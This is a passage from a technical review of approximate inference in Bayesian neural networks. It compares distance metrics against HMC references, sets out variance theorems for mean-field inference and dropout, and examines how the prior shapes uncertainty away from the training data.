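The largest effort to compare approximate methods with a reference was a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The organisers ran HMC on hundreds of specialised processors and asked entrants to reproduce its predictions with cheaper methods. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports hundreds of submissions, on tasks that included image recognition, medical images and regression. One track included UCI data with gaps. The organisers allowed entrants to add altered copies of the training data, but noted on the competition's question page, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, that the HMC sampler had not used such copies. A change that improved accuracy could therefore lower an entrant's score if it moved the predictions away from HMC's.

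All the winning entries used approximations with several peaks, and *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* concludes that representing several peaks of the posterior matters. It also argues that a faithful approximation should be more reliable across many real settings. That follows only if the exact predictive distribution is reliable in those settings, and far from the data its reliability depends on the prior.

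The gap task was probably scored with $W_2$. In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) use that distance and credit the set-up to a 2022 work by Wilson and colleagues, apparently the competition paper. They fit a BNN with a Gaussian process prior over functions. For small data sets, the exact posterior under this prior can be computed without HMC. They drew 1,000 samples from the exact posterior at the test inputs, computed $W_2$ to samples from each approximation separately at each input, and averaged over inputs. The sparse Gaussian process in the table is an approximation that summarises the data with 100 points. Outputs again have a standard deviation of 1.

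| Data set | Cinquin and Bamler's method | Earlier function-space method | Sparse Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Energy | 0.0035 | 0.0037 | 0.0042 |
| Wine | 0.057 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| Yacht | 0.0036 | 0.0052 | 0.0035 |

The new method is clearly closer to the exact posterior than the earlier one on concrete and wine, but the values for energy are too small to rank the methods. $W_2$ between two sets of samples is at least the difference between their means, which averages about 0.036 standard deviations for two sets of 1,000 samples from the same distribution. If the posterior standard deviation on energy is around 0.1, identical distributions would also give about 0.0036.

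The test inputs came from random splits, so these distances describe inference near the training data. Cinquin and Bamler also fitted a sine curve with a gap in the middle, but compared the uncertainty in the gap only by eye.

Their results show again that a good approximation to the posterior doesn't always predict well. On concrete, the sparse Gaussian process was by far the closest to the exact posterior, but its NLL was 0.97, compared with 0.46 for the new method. The exact Gaussian process had an NLL of 2.10. They chose the kernels for the NLL comparison separately, so the distances and the NLLs don't describe exactly the same models.

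One can also measure the distance between distributions over weights. Farquhar estimates $W_2$ between HMC samples of the weights and Gaussian approximations to see how much harm comes from assuming independent weights. This distance can be large even when the predictions agree, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. For uncertainty far from the data, the relevant distance is the one between predictions.

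### Divergence, total variation and agreement

Different measures of distance penalise different faults. The total variation distance is half the integral of $|p - q|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The table compares it with $W_2$ and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference to the approximation, for three approximations to the reference $\mathcal{N}(0, 2^2)$.

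| Approximation | Fault | $W_2$ | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5^2)$ | Too narrow | 1.5 | 6.11 | 0.58 |
| $\mathcal{N}(0, 3.5^2)$ | Too wide | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| $\mathcal{N}(1.5, 2^2)$ | Wrong mean | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

$W_2$ is the same for all three approximations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected increase in NLL if outputs follow the reference, so it is more than twenty times as large for the narrow approximation as for the others. Researchers concerned mainly with overconfidence should report the predicted widths alongside the Wasserstein distance, or at least state the direction of the difference.

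The divergence requires densities, which one has to estimate if the prediction is a list of samples, and it is infinite if the reference gives probability to outputs that the approximation gives zero probability. Cinquin and Bamler describe an extreme case, in which the divergence between a BNN and a typical Gaussian process prior is infinite however well the BNN is trained. This happens because the functions that a BNN can represent form a finite-dimensional surface inside the space of all functions, while the prior fills the whole space. They therefore use a regularised version. The Wasserstein distance remains finite for distributions that don't overlap and shrinks as they move closer, so it can also guide training. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) uses it to fit priors.

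Total variation never exceeds 1, which makes it easy to interpret, but it barely distinguishes a large error from a much larger one. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5, it is 0.997 if the means differ by 3 and practically 1 if they differ by 30.

For classifiers this is less of a drawback, because classes have no natural distance from each other. If every pair of classes counts as one unit apart, $W_1$ equals total variation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compares approximate methods with HMC by total variation and by agreement, the share of inputs for which both give the highest probability to the same class. Agreement does not measure confidence. For example, if HMC gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, an approximation with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 agrees on the top class but has a total variation of 0.40 from HMC. An approximation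 with 0.42, 0.44 and 0.14 disagrees on the top class, although its total variation is only 0.14.

The same work tested an ensemble of 50 networks and several stochastic-gradient samplers on small photographs. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of SGLD and SGHMC were, by total variation on ordinary photographs and by agreement on corrupted ones. This supports judging a method by its predictions instead of its derivation, since the samplers are more Bayesian in theory. Total variation is more useful than agreement for inputs far from the data, because the main concern there is overconfidence.

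### Units, tails and correlations

The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the output. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100, so an average over data sets is meaningful only if the outputs are standardised first. Even then, a distance of 0.05 can be a small error where the reference has a standard deviation of 1 and a serious one where the standard deviation is 0.06. Dividing the distance by the reference's standard deviation at each input would help if the goal is to measure relative error in the width.

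Rare outcomes contribute little to $W_1$. Suppose the reference gives a 1% probability to an output of 10, and the approximation moves that probability to an output of 0 but is otherwise perfect. $W_1$ is then 0.1, the same as for shifting the whole distribution by a harmless 0.1. $W_2$ is 1, so it is the better choice if large deviations matter. Sicking and colleagues supplement their Wasserstein distance with a tail measure, the average size of the worst 1% of standardised residuals, which would be about 2.9 for correct Gaussian predictions. None of the three methods they tested this way came close to that value, although Wasserstein dropout had the least extreme tails.

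Estimates from samples also get worse quickly as the number of outputs grows. In one dimension, the error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ samples in a unit cube lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and for more than two dimensions this spacing limits the accuracy. With 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, the spacing is about 0.5, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many samples. Any approximation's distance from the reference should therefore be compared with the distance between two independent runs of the reference sampler, which is above zero even though both runs target the same distribution.

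*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (2021) instead computes an upper bound on the distance. The distance is a minimum over all transport plans, so any single plan gives such a bound. The method runs two linked chains of samples, one for the exact posterior and one for the approximation, and uses the distance between the chains as the bound. Its tests include mean-field inference, Laplace and SGLD for logistic regression on two data sets, which is a much easier problem than inference in a BNN.

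Most applications avoid high dimensions by computing the distance at each input separately and averaging. This ignores how the predictions at different inputs vary together, which joint scores were designed to measure. For example, suppose that the outputs at two inputs in a gap are always equal under the reference, and each follows $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$. An approximation that draws them independently from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ has a distance of zero at each input, but the joint distributions are 1.08 apart in $W_2$. The approximation would underestimate the uncertainty of a sum or an average over the gap, since the sum of the two outputs has a variance of 4 under the reference and 2 under the approximation.

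## How approximate inference distorts uncertainty away from the data

An approximation that treats the outputs at two inputs as independent gives the wrong uncertainty for sums of outputs across a gap in the data, even if its uncertainty at each input is correct. Treating the weights as independent does more damage because it can make the uncertainty far too small at every input in the gap. For networks with one hidden layer, better training provably won't fix this.

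### Independent weights and the gap

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs):

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, \phi(u_i x + v_i), \qquad \phi(a) = \max(0, a).$$

Each unit is flat on one side of a point, its kink, and slopes on the other. Hold the input weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ fixed and let the output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ vary independently. The variances of independent quantities add, so

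$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \operatorname{Var}[b] + \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\, \phi(u_i x + v_i)^2.$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of the kink and a parabola on the other. It is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative coefficients gives another convex function. For an input $r = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ between two data clusters at $p$ and $q$, this means

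$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \le \lambda \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + (1-\lambda) \operatorname{Var}[f(q)] \le \max\big(\operatorname{Var}[f(p)], \operatorname{Var}[f(q)]\big).$$

If the standard deviation of the networks' predictions is at most 0.1 at both clusters, it must also be at most 0.1 everywhere in between. Foong and colleagues derived this in 2019, assuming that the output weights are independent but not that they are Gaussian.

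Correlated weights add a term $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\,\phi(u_i x + v_i)\,\phi(u_j x + v_j)$ to the output variance for every pair of units, and this term can be negative. Suppose three units have kinks at −1, 0 and 1, and their output weights are $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Their sum is a triangular hat of height $z$ over the gap between −1 and 1, and zero outside it. If the three weights keep the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but vary independently, the units no longer cancel outside the gap.

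| Variance of the output | $x=-1$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights vary together | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights vary independently | 0 | 1 | 8 | 26 |

Foong and colleagues checked on their sine wave that the independence assumption was the cause. They trained one ReLU network with mean-field inference on all weights, and another with fixed input weights and mean-field inference on the output weights alone. Both had convex variance. For a third network, they again fixed the input weights but computed the exact joint posterior of the output weights. Its uncertainty rose in the gap, although it had fewer random weights than the first network.

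The proof requires the square of the activation, $\phi^2$, to be convex. The square of tanh levels off, so the proof doesn't cover tanh networks, although mean-field inference failed with tanh too. Foong and colleagues point out an apparent exception in earlier work, a mean-field network with radial basis units whose uncertainty did increase in a gap in the data. Each of those units responds only near its own centre, so a unit centred in the gap can vary freely without affecting the fit elsewhere.

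### Why the weights have to compensate

If the input weights vary too, the kinks can move. For example, a single unit that has to pass through the data points (0, 0) and (3, 3) can have its kink anywhere between them, as long as its slope changes to match.

| Kink | Slope | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

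All three networks fit the data perfectly but differ between the data points. A mean-field approximation samples the kink and the slope independently, so it sometimes pairs them wrongly. A kink at 0 with a slope of 3 gives 9 at the second data point, and a kink at 2 with a slope of 1 gives 1. Foong and colleagues make the same argument with two units, and in their HMC samples the kinks fall in many different places between the data points.

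A mean-field approximation must therefore give up uncertainty to fit the data well, and the variational objective usually favours doing so. Suppose there are 100 training points, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and random weights make the output at each point vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 as well. This variation lowers the expected log-likelihood by $100 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 0.01) = 50$ nats. Reducing the standard deviation of one weight from 1 to 0.1 adds only 1.8 nats to the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. Mean-field inference can avoid some of this increase by switching off hidden units, since fewer weights then need small variances. Uncertainty in the gap does not raise the likelihood term, because there are no data there.

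### The theorems for mean-field inference and dropout

The convexity result leaves out real mean-field networks, whose input weights are random too. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* covers them with a slightly weaker bound. The network must be fully connected, with one hidden layer of ReLUs and an independent Gaussian on every weight. Let $r$ lie on the line segment between inputs $p$ and $q$. Then

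$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \le \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(q)]$$

if either of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are.
- The segment crosses a plane on which one input is zero, at a right angle, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.

If the variances at the two ends are equal, the standard deviation between them is at most 1.41 times its value at the ends. The proof splits the variance into a part from the output weights, which is convex as before, and a part from the input weights, which need not be. Because the input weights are independent, the second part is still restricted enough to give the bound.

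With one input and clusters at −1 and 1, the bound covers the whole gap between them, but it does not cover the gap between clusters at 1 and 3. People usually shift their inputs to have a mean of zero, so the origin tends to lie in the middle of the data, where the bound applies. The paper also reports similar behaviour, without proof, on lines between random points.

For Monte Carlo dropout on the same network, the variance is convex along every line, wherever the origin is, as long as dropout doesn't drop the inputs. The input weights are then fixed, so the first derivation applies directly. Dropping inputs as well causes a different problem, even in deep networks. If the network has a single input $x$, it receives zero instead of $x$ in some share of the runs. Those runs have the same distribution of outputs for every value of $x$, so if the mean prediction differs a lot between two values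 of $x$, the variance can't be small at both.

Neither theorem depends on the prior, the optimiser or the amount of data, so changing these cannot remove the limit. As a check, the paper trained the weight distributions of a 50-unit network to match a target variance curve with a hump in the middle, without using the variational objective. With both methods, the variance was too low near the origin and too high further out.

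Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex predictive variance, so convexity alone does not indicate an inference error. The theorems reveal an error only if the exact predictive variance of a ReLU network is higher in the gap than at the data on either side. HMC and the Gaussian process for the infinitely wide network gave almost identical predictions on two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout gave uncertainty as low there as at the data.

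### Whether depth removes the limit

With two hidden layers, the proof no longer works. The same paper shows that for any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous non-negative variance function $h$ on a bounded, closed region, some mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers matches both as closely as one likes. The construction uses nearly fixed weights to compute $g(x)$ and $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and one random output weight $w$ with mean 0 and variance 1:

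$$f(x) \approx g(x) + w\sqrt{h(x)}.$$

This has the right mean and variance at each input. But the same $w$ appears at every input, so all the deviations from the mean go up and down together, and the joint distribution of the outputs can be badly wrong. A similar theorem holds for dropout if it isn't applied to the inputs.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about depth. They argue that a deep network with independent weights can substitute for a shallow network with correlated ones, because multiplying layers together introduces correlations. If one layer has a random weight $c$ and the next has independent weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the products $ca_1$ and $ca_2$ share the factor $c$, and their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[a_1]\,\mathbb{E}[a_2]$. In a network without activations, three layers are enough to correlate every pair of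 entries in the combined weight matrix. They also extend the universality result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive density at each input, for networks with two hidden layers and an arbitrarily wide second layer, under some smoothness conditions.

Both sides accept each other's theorems but disagree about what training finds. The theorems for deep networks show only that good weight distributions exist. Farquhar and colleagues themselves warn that the construction may require very small weight variances, which the variational objective penalises. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.001 adds at least 6.4 nats to the penalty. With 50 units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, the construction has about 200 nearly fixed weights, which together add about 1,300 nats.

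Most of the evidence in *Liberty or Depth* concerns other questions than uncertainty in a gap:

- The paper ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations and one without. As the networks got deeper, leaving out the correlations cost less and less. This distance is between distributions over weights.
- On the Iris data set of flower measurements, full-covariance inference beat mean-field inference with one hidden layer but not with more.
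- On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a version of SWAG with independent weights had about the same NLL as one with correlations.
- On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the two versions of SWAG had an NLL of 0.86 and 0.82 with a 152-layer network. The calibration error was 0.057 without correlations and 0.028 with them.

The last three tests used inputs similar to the training data, where a method can do well without representing any uncertainty in gaps in that data. Leaving out the correlations also doubled the calibration error on ImageNet, so that result is less reassuring than the accuracy suggests.

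*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* compared the standard deviation of trained networks under each approximation with that of the limiting Gaussian process, at 300 points along the line through two clusters of training data. Between the clusters, mean-field inference and dropout often gave a standard deviation about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding hidden layers did not help. The results were similar with five inputs. On the naval gap splits of Foong and colleagues, two-layer mean-field networks still had a negative log-likelihood of 206 with tanh and 1,119 with ReLUs.

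Farquhar found a better result in his 2022 thesis, where a three-layer mean-field network became clearly less certain in a gap in the training data, though not as much as HMC. A one-layer network's uncertainty hardly increased there. Both sides found deep mean-field networks overconfident in the gap, but they disagree on how overconfident. Different priors and data could explain the difference.

An experiment in the 2020 paper suggests that the objective is at fault, not just the optimiser. A deep mean-field network started from weight distributions that already gave the right mean and a hump in the variance, but training with the usual variational objective removed the hump. A better optimiser would not have prevented this, because training was increasing the objective.

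### A consequence in active learning

In active learning, a model chooses which points to label next, typically those where it is least certain. The same paper reports a test of this on the naval data, which have 11,934 points and 14 inputs. Each model began with five random points and added the most uncertain remaining point 50 times. The table gives the typical error on test data. Always predicting the mean would score about 1.

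| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

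With one hidden layer, choosing points by mean-field uncertainty was about six times worse than choosing at random. This method kept selecting points far from the origin and took none from several clusters, including all the clusters nearest the origin. The theorem would lead one to expect this, although in 14 dimensions few points lie exactly between two others. Adding layers narrowed the gap, but partly because random selection got worse. With four layers, mean-field uncertainty did about as well as random selection, while the Gaussian process still cut the error by a factor of three.

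### Far outside the data

Beyond the outermost data, the variance formula has the opposite effect. The active units add terms that grow with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows roughly linearly. A mean-field ReLU network that is overconfident in a gap can therefore look reasonable at the edges of the same plot. Linear growth is still too slow if the true function curves away quickly, as the cubic does. With tanh, every unit levels off, so both the prediction and its epistemic uncertainty approach constants.

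Classifiers need a separate analysis because their final step turns scores into probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray as one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some distance, no unit switches on or off, so each class score is a straight line in $\alpha$. If the top score grows faster than the next by $\Delta$ per unit of $\alpha$, the gap between them is $\alpha\Delta$ plus a constant. With two classes, $\Delta = 0.5$ and no constant, the confidence is 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. The only exceptions are rays on which no single class score has the largest slope.

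Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to prevent complete confidence. For two classes, let the score be $w^{\mathsf{T}}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ now stands for all the outputs of the last hidden layer and $w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$. The score then has mean $m = \mu^{\mathsf{T}}\phi(x)$ and variance $s^2 = \phi(x)^{\mathsf{T}}\Sigma\,\phi(x)$. Averaging the sigmoid over this Gaussian gives approximately

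$$p(\text{class 1} \mid x) \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Far along a ray, $\phi(\alpha x)$ is close to $\alpha a$ for some fixed vector $a$. Both the mean and the standard deviation are then proportional to $\alpha$, which cancels:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}} \;\to\; \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\; \frac{\mu^{\mathsf{T}} a}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf{T}} \Sigma\, a}}.$$

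The exact limit of the averaged probability is the share of sampled networks whose score increases with distance, because far from the data each network gives one class a probability close to 1. That share is $\Phi(\rho)$, where $\rho = \mu^{\mathsf{T}}a / \sqrt{a^{\mathsf{T}}\Sigma a}$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Mean slope | Standard deviation of the slope | $\rho$ | Confidence in the limit |
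|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9999997 |

The limit is below 1 in every row, but in the last row it is too high to warn that an input is far from the data. The limit depends on how uncertain the slope is, and the slope far from the data comes from units that are usually active at the outer training points too. A large training set determines these units' weights precisely, which makes $\Sigma$ small and the limit high. Increasing $\Sigma$ by hand lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence at the training data.

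The Gaussian limits how high confidence can go, but the classifier can still be more confident about a distant input than a nearby one. In the third row, for example, if the score is proportional to $\alpha$ from the start, confidence rises from about 0.84 at $\alpha = 1$ towards 0.98.

### What linearised Laplace keeps and loses

The linearised Laplace approximation has a variance of $g(x)^{\mathsf{T}}\Sigma\,g(x)$ around its prediction, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With $P$ for the inverse variances of the prior, its covariance matrix is

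$$\Sigma = \Big[P + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^{\mathsf{T}}\Big]^{-1}.$$

Each training input makes the variance small in the direction $g(x_n)$, and the epistemic variance at a training input never exceeds the noise variance $\sigma^2$. A weight change that leaves all the training outputs unchanged keeps its full prior variance. The hat from the first example is such a change if the data lie at or beyond the edges of the gap. Linearised Laplace can therefore give high epistemic variance in the gap while keeping it low at the data.

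This depends on the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. MacKay noted in 1992 that the Laplace approximation needed a full covariance matrix for uncertainty to increase away from the data. Computing that matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so large networks need a simpler one. A diagonal matrix treats the weights as independent and so has the same problem as before.

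Although linearising the network adds another approximation, it makes the Laplace method consistent, because the Gaussian is the exact posterior of the linearised model for the given noise level and prior. Sampled Laplace uses the original network, where large weight changes that would cancel in a linear model do not cancel, which helps to explain its bad fit.

Linearised Laplace still has two weaknesses away from the data. It describes only functions close to one trained network, so it misses other solutions with kinks elsewhere. With ReLUs, the gradient also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the error bars jump too. Foong and colleagues saw this on the sine wave and used tanh for their Laplace results, so the method's good scores in the gaps don't show how well it works with ReLUs.

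### Ensembles and their votes

Training fits the weights of each deep ensemble member together, so they compensate for one another. The members can be three networks like those in the kink table, which no mean-field approximation can represent without also including bad fits. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the members differ by the right amount in the gap.

If the input weights are fixed, changing the height of the hat doesn't change the error on the training data, so training on the error alone leaves that height at its random starting value. The initialisation therefore determines the ensemble's spread in the gap. Adding weight decay reduces this spread, because it pulls the height towards zero in every member. The fixed random functions that improved ensembles in the experiments of Osband and colleagues counteract this.

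Far along a ray, each ReLU network in the ensemble gives one class a probability close to 1, so with two classes the ensemble's confidence approaches the fraction of members that predict the majority class. With five members, that fraction can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose the correct confidence is 0.84, as in the table, and each member independently predicts the more likely class with that probability. All five then agree 42% of the time, and the ensemble's confidence approaches 1. Adding members would make this rarer, but only if they are as varied as draws from the posterior.

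### Recent measurements

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, restore correlations between weights efficiently by writing each weight matrix as a product $W = AB^{\mathsf{T}}$ of two narrow matrices and using mean-field inference on the entries of $A$ and $B$. Weights that share a factor are correlated for the same reason as in the argument about depth, but within a single layer.

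The models were trained on adult intensive-care patients, air quality in Beijing and film reviews, then tested for higher epistemic uncertainty on newborn patients, air quality in Guangzhou and news articles, respectively. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the share of outputs for Beijing that fall inside the prediction intervals.

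| Method | Newborns | Guangzhou | News | Coverage, Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.770 | 0.492 | 0.622 | 79% |
| Correlated weights | 0.802 | 0.710 | 0.640 | 79% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.657 | 31% |

The air-quality result is the clearest. Mean-field inference and the correlated version have the same coverage on familiar data, but mean-field uncertainty can't be used to tell Guangzhou from Beijing at all. On the other two tasks, the differences between the two methods are within the variation between training runs. The ensemble ranks unfamiliar inputs well even though its intervals are far too narrow, so a good ranking is little evidence that the widths are right. None of these scores shows how wide the intervals should be in Guangzhou.

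Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured coverage outside the data on a curve with one input, $x^2\sin(10x)$. They trained on 370 noisy points in the middle of the range and tested on 130 points on either side. HMC with ReLUs had the lowest typical error in most cases, but its intervals for the curve contained almost none of the true values. Mean-field inference with ReLUs had better coverage and did best overall in the widest networks. Even so, its uncertainty estimates were poor, since with 200 units neither method became noticeably less certain outside the data.

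This seems to contradict the rest of the evidence, in which mean-field inference is the overconfident method and HMC the reference. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that their sampler did not move properly between the peaks of the posterior. If so, its samples don't represent the exact predictive distribution. The prior on the noise level could also be responsible. It is the positive half of a Gaussian with parameter 0.001, while the noise they added has parameter 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, the most probable noise level after seeing the data is only about 0.07, and even a perfect sampler would be too confident. The experiment is therefore good evidence that HMC can be badly overconfident in practice, but weak evidence that mean-field inference is closer to the exact predictive distribution.

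The same study found that mean-field inference can also fail in the other direction. With sigmoid units, its predictions got worse as the network got wider, and at 1,000 units they returned to the prior, unaffected by the data. Sheinkman and Wade explain this by citing a theorem that, for sigmoid-like activations, the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior predictive as the width grows, while the exact posterior does not. ReLU networks did not return to the prior in this way.

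Sheinkman and Wade also combined mean-field approximations by training a ReLU network with 20 hidden units from ten different starting points and averaging the predictions. By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction is the mean of the individual networks' variances plus the variance of their means. The limits on single mean-field networks apply only to the first term, so the combination can be uncertain where no single network is. Averaging improved accuracy and coverage outside the data. Stacking, which chooses the weights by how well each approximation predicts left-out training points, did about equally well.

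Averaging ten HMC runs brought no clear improvement, even though one run on the smallest network took as long as 35 mean-field runs. HMC can sample all the compensating changes that mean-field inference leaves out, but only if it reaches them in the available time, and ten runs with similar results don't prove that it has.

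## What exact inference would give, and how the prior decides it

A sampler that reached every kind of network that fits the data, in the right proportions, would give the exact predictive distribution, without the errors of mean-field inference and dropout. That distribution can still be very confident far from the data, and wrongly so. Its behavior there depends mostly on the prior.

### Certainty without data

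*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple example in which the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$. Once the data have ruled out $h$, only $g$ remains, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes at every input, however far from the data. In a noise-free version, from *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), a single observation is enough to rule out $h$.

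Observation noise changes little. Let $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1 + x^2$, with equal prior probability and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. At $x = 10$ the functions are 101 apart, and the epistemic standard deviation is 50.5. An observation at $x = 0$ that lies exactly on $g$ is five noise standard deviations from $h$, so it raises the odds in favour of $g$ to $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000 to 1. The epistemic standard deviation at $x = 10$ then falls to 0.2, even though there are no data near that point, and a second such observation reduces it to 0.0004.

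This certainty is justified if the truth is one of the two functions, just as a narrow band was right for Lorsung's cubic when physics guaranteed a cubic. If the truth is some third function, the prediction at 10 can be badly wrong and still be certain. People expect disagreement away from the data because neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but the prior also has to give substantial probability to functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

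### How the kernel sets the pattern

To keep inference errors out of the comparison, D'Angelo and Henning studied regression with infinitely wide networks. These are Gaussian processes, so their predictive distributions need no approximation. The formula for their epistemic variance at an input $x$ can be written as

$$k(x, x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on $x$ and the training inputs $x_i$. For the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, from the earlier Gaussian process example, the first term is constant. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point to estimate how common each input is. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is what most people want from a BNN.

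The kernel of a ReLU network is different. With one input and one hidden layer it is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the prior variances of the biases and of the weights (before scaling by width), $k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 x x'$, and $\cos\theta = k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}$. With $\sigma_b^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the prior variance is $2 + 2x^2$, so it grows with distance from the origin even before there are any data. The table gives the epistemic variance under both kernels after one observation at $x = 3$, with noise variance 0.04.

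| Input | Distance from the observation | Variance, Gaussian-shaped kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| −3 | 6 | 1.00 | 19.9 |

The inputs 9 and −3 are equally far from the observation at 3, but the ReLU network is much less certain at −3. The observation removes 95% of the prior variance at 9 and less than 1% at −3. Units that are active at 3 are usually active at 9 too, so the same weights determine both outputs. Most of the units active at −3 are inactive at 3.

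These numbers are consistent with the earlier finding that the Gaussian process for a ReLU network is more uncertain between two clusters of data than at them. The ReLU prior leaves uncertainty in gaps, but the amount also depends on where the origin lies. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that nobody has yet given a principled reason to treat this kernel's uncertainty as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

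They then ran HMC on finite networks with the same activations, using two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already looked much like that of the corresponding Gaussian process, so infinite width is probably not the cause of the pattern. They also tested the effect of the weight prior on a network with a one-dimensional input, using one prior with variances scaled to the width of the layer and one without scaling. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. This is as expected, because leaving out the scaling in a layer of 100 units makes the standard deviation of the units' combined contribution ten times as large.

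An infinitely wide ReLU network trained on pictures of digits was much more uncertain about one test digit than about one picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain piece of clothing, so the example shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not how often.

They also argue that good predictions and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. On data from a periodic function, they compared the Gaussian-shaped kernel with a periodic one. The periodic kernel halved the squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, and raised $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ by about 4, or odds of nearly 60 to 1 in its favour. Its predictive uncertainty also stayed low far outside the data. That is a fault if every unfamiliar input must be flagged as uncertain. But if the function keeps repeating, the low uncertainty is justified and the other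 kernel's uncertainty is larger than necessary. The odds come entirely from points inside the observed range, so they are no evidence that the pattern continues beyond it.

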